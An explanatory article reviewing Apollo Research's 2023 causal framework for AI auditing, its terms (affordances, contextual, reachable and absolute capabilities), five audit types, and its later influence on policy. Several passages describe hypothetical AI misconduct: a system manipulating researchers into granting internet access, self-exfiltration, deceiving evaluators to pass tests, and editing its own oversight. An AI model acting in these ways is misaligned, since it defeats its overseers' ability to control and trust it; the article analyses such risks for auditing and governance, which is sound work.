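# Apollo Research's "A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing" (2023)

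## The report, its origins and its basic terms

AI auditing is the practice of checking AI systems, and the organisations and procedures that produce them, for risks or breaches of rules. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023) proposes how such checks should work for the most capable general-purpose systems. Apollo Research, then a new London organisation that tested AI models for dangerous behaviour, published it on 8 November 2023. Its central claim is that a system should get more scrutiny the more it can do and the more it has access to (the internet, software tools, a large public). Under the framework, anyone who proposes to widen that access should have the proposal audited first. The paper traces the effects of AI systems on the world back to nine causes and matches five kinds of audit to them.

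### Apollo Research and the scope of the report

The report has eight authors, all of whom worked at Apollo at the time. According to a statement at the end, Lee Sharkey conceived the report and drafted every section, and Clíodhna Ní Ghuidhir edited throughout. The other six include Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's co-founder and chief executive, and Charlotte Stix, now its chief governance officer. The report appeared again on a preprint server on 18 January 2024, which is why some papers cite *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2024) as if it were a newer work.

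Apollo was only months old when it published the framework. Its founding statement, *Announcing Apollo Research*, set out a plan to build tests for deception, meaning cases where a model seems to share its developers' aims and conceals that it does not. The founders wanted to combine these tests with interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a neural network) and use the results in audits. Five days after the framework, Apollo published *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), which said that it wanted to be an external auditor of advanced AI systems.

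"A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing" argues that external auditors should have a place at every stage of development, and it was written by people who hoped to be auditors themselves. That does not make the argument wrong, but it is relevant when assessing it. In their announcement of Apollo Research, the founders listed paid auditing as a possible source of income and warned that chasing profit from it would create perverse incentives. The organisation's commercial side has since grown. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* now describes an organisation that studies scheming (AI systems covertly pursuing aims their developers did not intend) and sells a tool for monitoring AI agents. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced its change from a sponsored non-profit project into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission.

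Sharkey and colleagues limit themselves to extreme risks. They leave out bias and unfairness, which they class as nearer-term and smaller in scale, and narrow systems such as lethal autonomous weapons. They set no threshold for "extreme". Six months earlier, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) had suggested in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* a threshold of damage on the order of tens of thousands of lives or hundreds of billions of dollars, or a comparable disruption of the social and political order.

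"A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing" puts safety ahead of cost, political viability and the limits of current technology. It still maintains that regulators could and should put all of its proposals, which it calls a menu of options, into practice, but it offers little argument for this. Because it doesn't price the options, it is useful for spotting what a regulatory regime has left out, but less useful to a regulator with a fixed budget who has to decide which audit to set up first.

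### Auditing, evaluation and the earlier frameworks

Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, separate compliance audits from risk audits. A compliance audit compares an organisation or a system with predefined standards. In a risk audit, auditors ask open-ended questions about how something works to find and control dangers. The paper's first claim is that compliance audits alone are unlikely to give adequate assurance for large language models. One reason is that a compliance audit needs a standard to measure against, and in early 2023 there were hardly any for these models. The other is that a single model can be built into many products, so rules written for one sector, such as recruitment or medicine, fit it badly.

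Sharkey and colleagues consider compliance audits ideal where they are possible, but in 2023 they thought them premature in many areas of AI governance because the science of AI safety was not developed enough to supply the standards. They therefore use "auditing" broadly, to cover both checks against fixed rules and open-ended assessments of risk. An evaluation is a narrower kind of check that tests what an AI system can do or tends to do, and an audit may include one. For example, an auditor can inspect the locks on a data centre, or ask who in a company can veto a release, without running an evaluation.

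The drawback of using "audit" broadly enough to include risk assessments is that a bad result may rest on an expert's judgement, which the company can dispute, whereas a company that fails a compliance audit has broken a rule it could have read beforehand. Still, the premise that standards are immature has held up fairly well. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), even the best third-party assessments lack features that are standard in older industries, such as independent auditors who draw extensively on non-public information.

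The framework takes its distinction between dangerous-capability evaluations and alignment evaluations from Shevlane and colleagues (2023). The first kind tests whether a model is able to do serious harm, and the second tests whether it is inclined to. Mökander and colleagues (2023) had proposed auditing in three layers: governance audits of the developer, model audits before release, and application audits of the products built on the model. Apollo adopted their account of governance audits, which review the developer's management structures, document how the model was developed, and map who is responsible for what.

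Sharkey and colleagues disagree with both about the line between training and deployment, which they describe as arguably the keystone of earlier frameworks. They see the line as a proxy for how many people and machines a system can affect. Deployment matters to risk because that number can rise suddenly, but a system that can already affect many people and machines during training is no safer because it is still in training. Their example is online training, in which a model learns from data that its own activity generates. A chatbot that learns from conversations with real people is formally still in training, but it can already influence them. Deployment also comes in degrees, from giving a few trusted researchers access to publishing the weights for anyone to download.

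The contrast is a little overstated. Shevlane and colleagues already describe safe deployment as gradual, with the developer widening a model's exposure to the world as evidence of its safety builds up. If expanding a model's access to external tools could increase risk, they want the developer to evaluate the change before launch. They also suggest that even internal deployments, of coding assistants for example, could need evaluation. Mökander and colleagues want monitoring to continue after release. Apollo added a single variable that covers all these cases, and a rule attached to it.

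### Systems, affordances and capabilities

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* defines the variable *available affordances* as the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world. Examples are internet access, a code interpreter, a robot arm, and the people who read what the system writes.

Affordances belong to an *AI system*, which is a slightly broader concept than an AI model. A model consists of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and an architecture (the layout of the network they belong to). A system also includes standing material that shapes how the model responds. This material consists of text that a developer places ahead of every user's request, chiefly the *system prompt*; *scaffolding prompts*, which tell linked models what to do with one another's outputs; and *retrieval databases*, which store documents that the model draws on as it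 answers. A model with none of these additions still counts as a system.

Sharkey and colleagues focus on AI systems rather than models alone because of in-context learning, the ability of language models to pick up a skill from text in their input without any change to their weights. For example, adding documentation for attack software to the system prompt of a model with no skill at cyberattacks may make the system dangerous, even if an auditor has already cleared the model. They conclude that a new system prompt can be reason enough for a new audit.

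*Behaviour* is what a system actually does, together with the context in which it does it. (The authors count only behaviour that could be useful to the system or to a user, which excludes the random output of an untrained network.) Capabilities are behaviours that a system could show, and there are three sets of them:

- *Contextual capabilities* are what the system could do right now, with the affordances it has.
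- *Reachable capabilities* are the contextual ones plus whatever the system could do with further affordances that it could eventually obtain from where it is.
- *Absolute capabilities* are everything the system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances, whether or not it has a way of getting them.

The authors draw these as nested regions, and a little notation makes it plain why they nest. Write B(*a*) for the behaviours that a given system could show with a set of affordances *a*, and let *a*₀ be the set it has now. The contextual capabilities are B(*a*₀). The reachable capabilities are everything in B(*a*) for *a*₀ itself or for any set the system could get to from *a*₀. The absolute capabilities are everything in B(*a*) for any *a* at all. Since each definition ranges over at least as many sets of affordances as the one before it,

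contextual ⊆ reachable ⊆ absolute.

A system's actual behaviour always falls inside the contextual set. Its *propensity* is its tendency to show one behaviour in that set rather than another. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, usually refused politely when users asked for harmful or discriminatory content, but some users obtained it by "jailbreaking" the model, which meant finding wording that got round the refusals. The model had been capable of producing such content all along but had a propensity to refuse.

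If scrutiny is to grow with capability, regulators need a way to judge which of two systems is more capable, but capabilities do not lie along a single scale. Apollo Research acknowledges that a "less capable" system may have learned something that a "more capable" one has not. It therefore relies on the intuition that the more capable of two general systems has learned almost everything the other has, and more. This works for models a generation apart, but it helps little in comparing systems with similar overall capability and different strengths.

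### One model in three states

Suppose a developer has a language model that can already hold a conversation and operate a web browser. From then on, only the model's surroundings change, while its weights and prompts stay the same.

| | In cold storage | Loaded, no internet | Loaded, with a browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available affordances | None | A terminal and the researchers who use it | The terminal, the researchers and the web |
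| Contextual capabilities | None | Conversation | Conversation and browsing |
| Reachable capabilities | None | Conversation, plus whatever the system could persuade the researchers to enable | Conversation and browsing, plus whatever it could do with tools it finds online |
| Absolute capabilities | Conversation, browsing, use of online tools | Unchanged | Unchanged |

In cold storage, the model is a file on a disk. It can do nothing, and it cannot change that. An engineer might load it, but the model cannot make this happen, so conversation is not even a reachable capability. It is still an absolute capability, because the model would converse if it had certain affordances (a computer to run on, a person at the keyboard).

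When the model runs on a machine without internet access, its contextual capabilities include conversation but not browsing. Whether browsing is *reachable* depends on the researchers who talk to it. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a dangerous system that can only converse with researchers, and argue that, with sufficient absolute capabilities, it might manipulate them into giving it internet access. Its contextual capabilities would then be small but its reachable capabilities dangerously large, so an auditor who considered only what it could do in its current setting would badly underestimate it.

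Then the engineer connects the browser. Browsing is now contextual, and whatever the system can do with the tools it finds online becomes reachable. The authors illustrate this with arithmetic. GPT-4, they suggest, may be unable to add two six-digit numbers, so the sum lies outside its contextual capabilities. With web access it could find a calculator and get the answer, so the sum lies within its reachable ones. (The illustration belongs to 2023; today's leading models can do the sum without a calculator.)

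The absolute capabilities stay fixed across all three columns. In offline training, by contrast, a model learns from a fixed body of text, and its absolute capabilities may grow a great deal. Its contextual and reachable capabilities stay narrow because it can only output predictions for the current batch of data. From the outside, little seems to have changed until someone puts the model to use.

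Two of the boundaries are imprecise. If the system can already browse, opening a calculator page is just more browsing, so the addition could also be called contextual. The authors treat the calculator as a further affordance that the system has yet to obtain, but they don't specify how many steps still count as "right now".

The outer boundary of absolute capabilities is a bigger problem, because the definition allows "any hypothetical set of affordances" and the paper mentions other language models among the things that can receive a system's output. If one hypothetical affordance is a far stronger model that answers requests, then any system able to pass on a message has the absolute capability to do nearly everything the stronger model can do. Presumably nobody intends that reading. In practice, an auditor would have to consider only affordances that someone might plausibly supply, and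 those change over time. Shevlane and colleagues list, among the limits of evaluation, that a model might later use as tools other models that did not exist when evaluators tested it.

### Where the system ends and its affordances begin

The three-state example had to keep the prompts fixed because Sharkey and colleagues treat prompts as part of the system. An engineer who gives a model a browser often also gives it written instructions for using the browser. They class the browser as an affordance and the instructions as a prompt. They divide scaffolding in the same way. The program that passes outputs from one model to the next influences affordances, while the prompts that go with it shape capabilities.

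Elsewhere, "A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing" holds that wider affordances leave absolute capabilities unchanged, and it calls the two "orthogonal". It also holds that changing a model's prompt changes its absolute capabilities, because the prompt alters the function that the system computes. These statements are consistent, but together they imply that installing a single tool with its instructions can change both affordances and absolute capabilities. The bottom row of the table stays fixed only because the model in the example already had the skills to browse. If it had needed to learn them from the instructions, that row would have changed too.

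Retrieval makes the line between a system and its affordances look even more arbitrary. If a developer loads documentation for attack software into a retrieval database, that changes the system under the paper's definitions, and its absolute capabilities may rise. If the same documentation is on a public website and the developer turns on web search instead, the system's affordances expand, but its absolute capabilities stay the same by definition. The model may read the same pages and gain the same skill either way.

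One way to remove the inconsistency between the database and the website is to define absolute capabilities over every hypothetical prompt as well as every hypothetical affordance. A new prompt could then never change those capabilities. But this would defeat the purpose of moving from models to systems, which was to make a new prompt show up as a change in what the auditor had approved.

Apollo's report mainly recommends an audit when a developer proposes to change a system's affordances, and a renewed audit when the developer changes its prompts or databases. Adding a browser with instructions therefore triggers an audit whichever kind of change it counts as, so the unclear line between the two does limited damage to the recommendation. It is harder to say who is responsible for the audit when a business makes both kinds of change at once, by licensing a model that another company trained,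 writing its own system prompt and connecting the result to its customer records. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a closely related problem in regulation, where the ambiguous boundary between model and system makes it hard to determine which obligations fall on which actor, and whether a modification changes the model or the parts around it.

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system differently. Under Recital 97, a model becomes an AI system only when further components, such as a user interface, are added. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* also counts an interface for inputs and outputs as part of the system, and the European Commission likewise regards AI agents as AI systems because they will usually have some form of interface. Sharkey and colleagues count a bare model as a system and treat interfaces as affordances outside it. The model in cold storage is therefore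 an AI system by Apollo's definition but not by the Act's. Connecting a browser doesn't change the system as Apollo defines it, though under the Act it arguably adds a component. Apollo's recommendations have to be translated into the Act's terms before they can be used in European law.

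## The chain of causes and the five kinds of audit

An AI system can harm people only through what it does, so Sharkey and colleagues trace its effects back through its behaviour to the nine causes, which they call determinants. They go back this far because they think auditing should find a source of risk before any damage occurs, and waiting for dangerous behaviour may be too late.

### From an effect back to its causes

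One of the paper's examples is a system that can tell people how to build a biological weapon. If its developer publishes the weights and a malicious user follows the system's instructions, the effect is an attack, and the behaviour behind it is the text the system wrote. That behaviour required the system to be capable of writing the instructions and to have a user who wanted them (an affordance, in the framework's terms).

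The system could write the instructions because its network contained the relevant knowledge. That knowledge is part of the network's *mechanistic structure*, the algorithms it carries out internally. Learning produced this structure using computation and training data, in this case data about pathogens. The developer chose the data and the amount of computation when it designed the training run, or *training-experiment* in the paper's terms.

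The user's access has separate causes. Here the developer granted it through a decision about deployment, but a thief who copied the weights from a badly protected server would have opened the same access. Security therefore helps determine access, alongside deployment design. Governance, which includes laws, norms and a company's own structure, influences what the company's staff decide about training, deployment and security. The "chain" is closer to two branches that start from governance, one leading to capability and the other to access, and meet at behaviour.

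| Determinant | Audit that checks it | Main recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Available affordances | Deployment, training design, security | Audit every proposal to change them |
| Absolute capabilities and propensities | System evaluations | Test during and after training, with binding action plans |
| Mechanistic structure | System evaluations | Add interpretability to the tests as soon as possible |
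| Learning | System evaluations | Audit in proportion to the expected gain in capability |
| Effective compute and training data | Training design | Assess slightly smaller systems first; filter dangerous data |
| Security | Security | Military-grade information security; mandatory incident reports |
| Deployment design | Deployment | Audit deployment plans |
| Training-experiment design | Training design | Register and approve large experiments in advance |
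| Governance and institutions | Governance | Make developers transparent to regulators |

The attack in the example could have failed at several of these points. The developer could have removed the pathogen data before training, an auditor could have found the capability in a test, or a regulator could have blocked the release. None of these checks is certain to work. Filtering data, for instance, makes a skill harder to acquire, but a model may still work out how to make a dangerous chemical from data about similar safe ones.

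### What each audit is for

In a companion post, *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, Apollo Research explains how each kind of audit should reduce risk. System evaluations do so directly when they reveal a dangerous system before it gets wider access. They also let researchers work on alignment (making systems pursue the aims their developers intend) by trial and error, replacing techniques that fail. Without good tests, a developer may discover that its model is misaligned only after release, when the first failure could be a catastrophe.

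Training design audits come earlier and are meant to stop dangerous systems from being built. Auditors examine the data, the amount of computation and the plan for the training run, including any access the system will have to the outside world during training. Apollo would extend governance audits beyond the developer to the institutions that regulate and audit AI.

Deployment audits and security audits both deal with access. A deployment audit assesses the access a developer intends to grant: who gets it, when, and whether they can run the system, fine-tune it, or download its weights. A security audit aims to prevent unintended access, such as theft of the weights or a system copying itself out of the company's computers. The same people can end up with the weights through publication or poor security, but auditors review the developer's plan in a deployment audit and try to break in during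 a security audit.

The best reason to have all five kinds of audit is that no single one is reliable. If three checks each missed a fifth of dangerous systems, and their failures were independent, together they would miss fewer than one in a hundred. Apollo Research makes the same argument without numbers, and prefers methods whose errors are uncorrelated. But the audits it proposes are not fully independent, because deployment audits are supposed to rely on the results of system evaluations. If an evaluation wrongly clears a model, the deployment audit will probably start from the same mistake.

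### Why scrutiny should rise with capability and access

The argument for proportional auditing is that harm takes both capability and access. A powerful system that can reach nothing does no damage, and a weak one does little damage however many people use it. Increasing either can therefore make a system more dangerous, so Sharkey and colleagues want the level of auditing to rise with both. They name four things that determine access:

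- Distribution is the number of people who interact with a system and how far it is built into other systems. The authors want a fresh audit before each stage of a release.
- Tools and scaffolding let a system act through software or machines. In one scaffold, Tree of Thoughts, one model proposes several next steps and another rates them. The authors thought the models of 2023 too unreliable to get the most out of such arrangements, but expected slightly better ones to gain a great deal.
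- Online training can give a system access to real people before its release.
- Guardrails restrict access, so weakening them widens it. A developer might require an autonomous agent to ask a human before it goes online, spends money, runs code or starts copies of itself. Dropping any of these requirements gives the agent new opportunities even though nobody has installed anything.

Each change should trigger an audit because it can make an earlier result obsolete. Even if the weights are identical to those that passed last month's tests, the tests only covered what the system could do in its setting at the time.

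However, the premise that harm requires both capability and access supports a weaker conclusion, that capability alone justifies more auditing only if access might widen later. If a system has no access and never will, making it more capable adds no danger, and extra scrutiny is wasted. Sharkey and colleagues have good reasons to expect that access might widen. Developers build systems to use them, valuable systems attract thieves, and a sufficiently capable system might escape or persuade someone to release it.

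These reasons complicate the claim that capability and access are "orthogonal", because "A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing" also warns that the two may become "positively correlated" in highly capable systems. The statements are compatible if the first is about definitions and the second is a prediction. But the prediction weakens the framework's central rule, because nobody proposes a theft or an escape, so auditing every *proposal* to widen access cannot catch them. Much of the safety of the most capable systems then depends on security. The paper concludes that developers should be careful about building such systems at all, which is an argument for restraint in training as much as for audits of access.

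"Proportional" also implies more precision than the framework provides. A system with both greater capability and wider access than another should clearly get more scrutiny. But the framework doesn't determine whether a very capable model serving fifty researchers deserves more of an auditor's time than a mediocre one serving fifty million customers. That would require an estimate of how risk depends on each factor. The causal chain shows auditors where to look, but it is a diagram without equations or probabilities, so it doesn't provide that estimate.

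### Effective compute and small updates

Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training multiplied by its efficiency. A developer that triples its computation and doubles its efficiency has six times the effective compute, but a regulator who counts only calculations will see a threefold increase.

An experiment at Google shows how much the two measures can differ. In *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022), Tay, Wei and colleagues briefly continued the training of PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, on a different mix of tasks. PaLM had learned by predicting the next word, and the new mix also had it fill in gaps in a text. They did this from several points in the original run. One version, trained with about 1,075 zettaFLOPs in total (a zettaFLOP is 10²¹ calculations), performed about as well across a range of language tasks as ordinary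 PaLM did after roughly 2,500, so its relative efficiency was 2,500 ÷ 1,075, or about 2.3. Giving the fully trained model the same extra training added only 0.16% to the computation already used.

Sharkey and colleagues cite this work to support their claim that fine-tuning at 0.1% to 1% of the cost of pretraining (the long first phase of training) can "drastically" improve a model. They conclude that the need for an audit should depend on how much capability a training phase may add, even if it involves few updates. "Drastically" is a little strong for this example. The updated model beat the original on 21 of 26 standard language tasks, but its results on a set of harder problems were uneven, rising from 69.1 to 86.1 on one and falling from 92.3 to 86.5 on another.

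*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), published a month after the framework, offers better support. It estimates how much extra training computation would match the benefit of various inexpensive improvements. Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, gained as much on some tests as it would have from more than 20 times the training computation, at about 0.1% of the original training cost. One agent scaffold improved results on a coding test by more than a tenfold increase in training computation would have, with no further training, although it cost about 80 times as much to run. These estimates are based on other researchers' published results, and each applies to particular tests rather than to general ability. Even so, they make it hard to defend a rule that exempts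 updates just because they are small.

European guidance takes a different approach to the related question of when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the provider's legal duties. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is close to Apollo's reasoning. But the indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original training computation, about 200 times the share that Google used for its update to PaLM.

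Sharkey and colleagues consider effective compute, a possible replacement for raw computation, too hard to measure to be a practical policy lever. They expect regulators to track raw computation and algorithmic progress separately. Yet they also recommend strict controls on experiments "above a certain level of effective compute", which regulators could not enforce without measuring effective compute.

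Later research has made the measurement look harder still. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. To reach a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer, and to reach a more demanding one it needed 29 times as much. Efficiency is then not a fixed number by which one can multiply the computation, because it depends on how much computation there is. This also affects Apollo's proposal to study slightly smaller systems before approving larger ones, since a small trial may understate what a new method will add at full scale. (The experiments used very small models, so the figures for today's scale are extrapolations.)

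The pace of improvement is just as uncertain. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is that the computation needed for a given capability falls about tenfold each year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Over two years, that range compounds to between fourfold and 2,500-fold. A regulator who set a limit on raw computation today could hardly know what capabilities it would permit by then.

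### What a test can and cannot establish

A single success is enough to show that a system has a dangerous capability, no matter how contrived the prompt was or how many attempts came before. To show that a system has no *propensity* to use the capability, an evaluator has to establish how it behaves in all of an enormous number of possible settings, or at least in a representative sample of them. Sharkey and colleagues therefore expect dangerous capabilities to be easier to evaluate than alignment.

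By a standard statistical rule, if a system behaves well in 3,000 tests drawn at random from the situations it will meet, an evaluator can be about 95% confident that it misbehaves less than once in a thousand uses. With ten million daily uses, it could still misbehave almost ten thousand times a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is doubtful if the system can tell them apart and has a reason to behave well when tested.

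Behavioural tests also cannot prove that a *capability* is absent. A model that fails a test may lack the skill, or the evaluators may not have found the prompt, tool or fine-tuning that would bring it out. Sharkey and colleagues recommend fine-tuning the model towards the dangerous task because this gives a rough upper limit on what prompts alone could achieve, but a user with better methods might still exceed the result. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) proposed that regulators require developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations, including that evaluators tried hard enough to elicit the capability.

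Apollo's long-term answer is interpretability. If researchers could see that a network contained no knowledge of dangerous pathogens, they could predict that no prompt would extract it. In 2023 Apollo thought existing methods were inadequate for such predictions, and asked for secure forms of access that would let outside auditors develop better methods. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) repeated that rigorous evaluations should include techniques for looking inside the model.

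Apollo Research also warns in its companion post that developers may train their models to pass known tests, and that a model that passes every test may simply be unusually good at deception. Apollo suggests keeping some tests secret and using them rarely.

Evaluations can be risky because evaluators may have to draw out the dangerous behaviour they are testing for. Sharkey and colleagues compare this to gain-of-function research in biology, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. For models considerably larger than those of 2023, they want official certification for the people who do such work and a risk assessment before certain experiments. Auditors could report the results to regulators without necessarily sharing them with the developer.

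### The most demanding proposals

The framework's strictest requirement is that developers register training experiments that involve highly capable systems, large amounts of effective compute or wide access, and get approval before starting them. The developer, the auditors and the regulator would each assess the risks, and a publicly accountable institution would make the final decision.

For open weights, the burden of proof would fall on the developer, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Apollo Research words this rule in two ways. In its discussion, a developer must demonstrate that the risks are "sufficiently small", but in the summary of recommendations it must demonstrate that the weights are safe. This matters because Apollo also holds that behavioural tests cannot prove a capability absent. Read literally, the stricter version would rule out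 publishing almost any highly capable model until interpretability improves. The milder version leaves room for judgement, but Apollo doesn't specify what counts as sufficiently small.

Sharkey and colleagues also propose controls on publishing research into AI capabilities. Independent experts would assess a paper's risks to national security before it was published. A paper that makes training more efficient raises the effective compute of everyone who reads it, including people who would misuse it. Sharkey and colleagues note that such controls are normal for nuclear technology. They doubt that AI companies would restrain themselves, because publishing brings prestige and attracts researchers.

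Apollo Research argues that a worrying test result should have consequences fixed in advance, such as a halt to training or a ban on release. Some of these consequences could be written into the training code, so that a run stops automatically. Apollo Research sees little purpose in running dangerous evaluations without such plans. It adds that auditors need legal backing, and that regulators should choose the auditor, because an auditor that depends on a few large customers has a reason to please them.

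Sharkey and colleagues cite a survey as evidence that many measures of this kind have broad support. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 51 experts what leading AI companies should do. They found that 94% agreed that external scrutiny should increase in proportion to capability, 92% that companies should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, and 84% that companies should not publish the weights of powerful models unless they have shown that doing so is safe enough. The support came partly from inside the industry, since about half of the respondents worked at AI companies. But the survey sought out people with a record in AI safety and governance, and Schuett and colleagues suspected that the abstract wording of the statements had raised agreement.

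The respondents endorsed milder versions of two of the strictest proposals. While 78% supported having companies register large training runs with a state body, the statement they were shown did not mention approval. Another statement, supported by 98%, called for companies to review their own research for potential harms before publication, which is the kind of self-regulation that Sharkey and colleagues consider insufficient.

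## How the framework has been used in AI policy

Most documented uses of the framework in AI policy are Apollo's own, in its advice to governments and its later papers. Citations by people with no tie to Apollo are hard to find. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI shares several features with the framework, but no public record shows that its drafters took them from Apollo.

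### Apollo's advice to governments

In December 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on its new duties under the White House's executive order on AI. In its reply, Apollo Research cited the framework for its definition of affordances and for a set of checks before public release. For example, developers should identify their customers before deciding how much access to give them, and outsiders should try to get past the filters on a system's inputs and outputs.

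The reply also changed the framework in useful ways. Apollo told NIST that evaluators should examine a system together with "all affordances that could realistically be made available to it". The word "realistically" excludes the absurd affordances that the framework's definition of absolute capabilities had allowed, although someone still has to judge what is realistic. Apollo also recommended using affordances to sort models into risk tiers, so that standards would not overburden developers of low-risk models, a burden the framework had largely set aside.

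The framework recommends auditing every proposal for wider access, but Apollo told NIST only that a change in affordances can alter a system's risks and make it necessary to review earlier assessments.

Apollo Research's *Our Current Policy Positions* (21 June 2024) names the framework as the basis for one of its five positions, which is that evaluations should take place at every stage of a system's life that matters for risk. This includes testing a system before a company starts using it internally, and reassessing risk when additional affordances would change the system's risk profile. Over the previous six months, Apollo had advised officials, including people at the EU's AI Office, the UK AI Safety Institute, Singapore's media and technology regulator and the UN's advisory body on AI. So the framework's ideas reached policymakers, but Apollo does not report what they did as a result.

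By the end of 2024, Apollo Research was also helping to draft the EU code and taking part in European work on technical standards and in a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, according to its *18-month update* (2024).

Apollo Research's claims about its influence later became considerably stronger. An early version of its *An Overview of Our Current Governance Efforts* said that its work on dangerous-capability evaluations had informed its own input into the EU code and several US bills. A later version said that this work had informed "legislative frameworks on both sides of the Atlantic", but Apollo does not point to any clause that its work changed. Both versions cite newer papers in support and do not mention the 2023 framework.

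### Permissions and deployment context

Apollo's biggest addition to the framework's vocabulary came in November 2025 with *The Loss of Control Playbook*, in which Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) consider how people might lose the ability to direct or stop AI systems. All four authors worked at Apollo, and Stix had also co-written the framework. They take their definition of an AI system from it and define affordances in almost the same words. They then add two variables:

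- *Permissions* are the authorisations a system has to exercise its capabilities through its affordances.
- *Deployment context* is the system's intended use combined with the environment in which it operates.

If a company connects a system to its email server, the server is an affordance in the framework's original terms. To distinguish a system that may only read messages from one that may also send them, an auditor would have to treat reading and sending as separate affordances. With permissions, both systems have the same affordance and only their authorisation differs.

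Permissions give a company an option between granting a tool and withholding it. Stix and colleagues recommend asking whether the task requires the tool, then working out everything the tool would make possible, and then restricting permissions to the minimum the task needs. Computer security specialists call this last step the principle of least privilege. Some of the framework's guardrails also fit more naturally under permissions than under affordances. For example, a payment account is an affordance, and a rule that an agent must ask a human before spending money limits what the agent is authorised to do with it.

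However, the effect of a permission depends on how it is enforced. A system cannot send email if the email server rejects everything it tries to send. But if the only barrier is a line in the system prompt telling it not to, sending email remains among its contextual capabilities, and the company is relying on its propensity to obey. An auditor who recorded both cases as "no permission to send" would miss this difference, which the original framework was designed to expose. Stix and colleagues also warn that future systems might manipulate users into granting them more permissions, the same concern that led Sharkey and colleagues to define reachable capabilities.

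The framework measures an AI system's access but captures little about what depends on the system. With the same tools and the same fifty users, a system could do far more damage at an electricity company than at a travel agency. To fill this gap, Stix and colleagues want deployers to decide whether the deployment context is high-stakes, as in critical infrastructure, the military or AI research, and whether a failure could spread to connected systems.

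They also partly define how bad an outcome must be to count as serious, which the framework did not do for "extreme" risks. They class an event as a "deviation" if it falls below the economic threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies use to identify national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control is worse but still possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control means human extinction. They intend these boundaries to be approximate.

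Stix and colleagues also omit a substantial part of the framework. It gives two grounds for scrutiny, capability and access, but their practical advice uses only access. They base this advice on affordances, permissions and context because they think researchers do not yet understand well enough how capabilities and propensities contribute to loss of control. This makes the advice easier to follow, since a company can list a system's tools more easily than it can rank the system's abilities. But if the company replaces the model with a much more capable one and changes nothing else, the list stays the same.

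### Internal deployment and the AI Act

Internal deployment is an obvious test of the framework's view that risk can begin before a model is released. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, points out that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. The 2026 version of the paper cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that companies' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

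Apollo made internal deployment a main subject of its policy work with *AI Behind Closed Doors*, published in April 2025. The paper discusses the access an internal system might need to read, change or run parts of its own hardware, weights, training process and oversight mechanisms, or those of its successors. In the framework's terms, these kinds of access are affordances. They are particularly dangerous because a system that can edit its own oversight could widen its access without anyone proposing the change.

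Pistillo, who works at Apollo and co-wrote *The Loss of Control Playbook*, asks whether the AI Act covers models that a company uses only in-house. The Act applies to companies that put AI *systems* into service or place general-purpose *models* on the market. It does not mention putting a model into service, so a model that never leaves the company seems not to be covered.

Pistillo's most persuasive answer starts from the premise that a model generally needs other software around it to be useful in-house, which makes it part of a system. Under Recital 97 of the Act, if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. The obligations for general-purpose models would therefore apply to it.

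The framework supports only the first step of Pistillo's argument, that a model needs to be part of a system before it can do much in the world. Pistillo cites the framework's definitions of "AI system" and "affordances" to help show this. The definitions fit this purpose rather loosely, since the framework already counts a model on its own as a system. The Act's concept of an AI system, which Pistillo also cites, suits the argument better.

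Other legal obstacles would remain however affordances were defined. Recital 97 exempts a provider's own model if the provider uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could argue that an in-house research assistant qualifies. Another exemption covers systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads it narrowly, borrowing a distinction from EU chemicals law between small-scale laboratory research and research aimed at a product. On this reading, the exemption could cover a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study it, but probably not one that helps build the company's next product. California's Senate Bill 53 avoids much of this difficulty by expressly requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use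 of their frontier models.

Pistillo's paper shows that the framework's terms are useful in legal analysis, but Pistillo works at Apollo, so the paper is not evidence that others have adopted the framework. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), which proposes identifiers for AI systems, appears to come from outside Apollo and lists the framework in its references, but this shows only that its authors knew of the framework.

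### The EU Code of Practice

The closest resemblance to the framework in official policy is in the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on 10 July 2025. Independent experts led by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted its safety and security chapter, which applies only to the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk".

Under Measure 1.2, companies that sign the chapter agree to evaluate a model at "trigger points" throughout its life. They can define these points by time, training computation, stage of development, user access, the computation available when the model runs, or affordances. The measure uses Apollo's word "affordances" and includes something close to Apollo's idea that a change in what a model can reach is a reason to test it again.

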